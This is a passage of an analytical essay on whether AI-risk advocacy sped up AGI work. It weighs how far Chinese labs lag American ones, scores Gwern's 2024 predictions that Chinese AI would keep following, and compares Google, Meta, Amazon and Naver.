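Another participant argued that even if the movement had made people begin serious work on AGI ten years early, a world without it would reach AGI less than four years after ours, because the late starters would have better hardware and could make the easy discoveries quickly. Video games would have kept graphics chips improving in the meantime. This argument depends on hardware being the main constraint. If progress needs a long series of ideas that each build on the last, late starters would find it harder to catch up.

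Nobody in these discussions offered data, and the lag doesn't show which view is right. If G is 7 and s is 0.9, a one-year acceleration implies that China would have been 5.8 months behind without the movement, and a five-year acceleration implies that it would have been one month behind. A ten-year acceleration implies that China would have been five months ahead, which is hard to believe, but if s is 0.95, the same acceleration implies a Chinese lag of one month.

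### Gwern's case that China follows

In November 2024 Gwern argued in *The State of Chinese AI* that Chinese AI would keep following American AI even if the United States lifted its chip controls. Chinese companies had many advanced chips, but these were scattered in small groups, and training a frontier model takes one enormous cluster. He thought their lack of will mattered more. Copying a proven American product was safer than attempting something new, investors could hold the founder of a failed startup personally liable, and he saw nobody at Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent willing to make a huge bet. He concluded that China would always be "just 6 months behind", and that catching up might get harder as training runs grew.

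Gwern presented this as an extreme case for the sake of argument. He does not know Mandarin, and he wrote that he did not necessarily believe all of it very strongly. But he gave readers questions to ask after 6, 12 and 18 months.

| Date | Gwern's question | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Where did the latest result that everyone is rushing to imitate come from? | Partly China, because of R1 |
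| November 2025 | Is the world's best AI data centre in mainland China? | No |
| May 2026 | Do you use a Chinese model for the hardest tasks because it is undeniably better? | No |

Gwern's six-month test went partly against him. DeepSeek released R1 two months after he wrote, and laboratories around the world copied its training method. But R1 was a response to OpenAI's o1, and SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* reports that people rarely used R1 for valuable work. SemiAnalysis also puts DeepSeek-V3 almost level with GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. Gwern had also asked whether readers would be reading research papers in Mandarin or English. They were reading them in English, but this was a poor test because DeepSeek publishes in English.

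He was right about data centres. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report, the United States has 5,427 AI data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and American private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times China's. The largest sites were American too. He was also right about May 2026, when CAISI had just found that DeepSeek-V4 was eight months behind.

His suggestion that catching up might get harder has proved less accurate. Training runs have grown enormously since 2024, yet K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier when Moonshot published its weights than R1 was at its release. Chinese labs have also made original improvements that American researchers had good reason to study, such as DeepSeek's attention method, but they were still behind the frontier in December 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes them as in "perpetual catch-up"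 because the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable work.

If Gwern is right about the reasons, s is close to 1, because Chinese labs do what American labs have just done. The lag is then the time needed to copy, and an American slowdown would slow China as well. But a company may follow because it takes less effort than leading. DeepSeek wants AGI and has its own research programme, so if American labs stopped for several years, it might carry on alone, more slowly. China's record doesn't show whether this would happen, because its labs have had American labs to follow throughout.

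### Other companies as comparison cases

Gwern ends by asking where European, Japanese and South Korean deep learning is. Other countries and other American companies could also serve as comparisons, and some of them face neither chip export controls nor a shortage of money.

Google is the best comparison for the years before 2020. It invented the transformer, had its own chips and could easily have paid for GPT-3. Its language models up to 2018 drew little on the work of the risk-linked labs, so they show fairly well what a rich company did with the technology for ordinary reasons. The comparison is weaker after February 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2. Google had also owned DeepMind since 2014 and merged it with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, so today's Google is not separate enough from the risk-linked labs to compare with today's OpenAI.

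Meta had no founding link to the movement and could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford. In April 2026 its model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, two months after the first models reached that level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same month, was about five months behind by the same method. This comparison can't establish that chips and money explain the other three months of China's lag, because Meta's lag varies too much from release to release. A year earlier, Meta's best open model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored well below R1, which was over two months older. Meta's researchers also learned from OpenAI at least as easily as Chinese researchers did, so s is at least as high for Meta as for China.

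Amazon is a similar case. According to Raschka, its open model Ergo was 175 days behind when the company published the weights on 1 December 2026, compared with 64 days for K3.1 Pro, which came from a Chinese startup with far less money. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so it had less need for a leading model of its own and is hardly independent of the risk-linked labs.

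Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, is closer to a proper control for China. It had a search business like Baidu's, worked in a language that American models handled badly, and had free access to Nvidia's chips. In May 2021, a month after Huawei and Peng Cheng Lab released PanGu-α, it announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean model with 204 billion parameters. Because Naver has never faced the chip controls, its progress since 2022 could help separate their effect from the other causes of China's lag, although it has a much smaller home market and much less to spend. The comparison can't show whether AI risk advocacy sped up deep learning, because Korea and China reached that scale at nearly the same time by following the same American model, GPT-3. Naver's researchers described HyperCLOVA as a Korean version of it.
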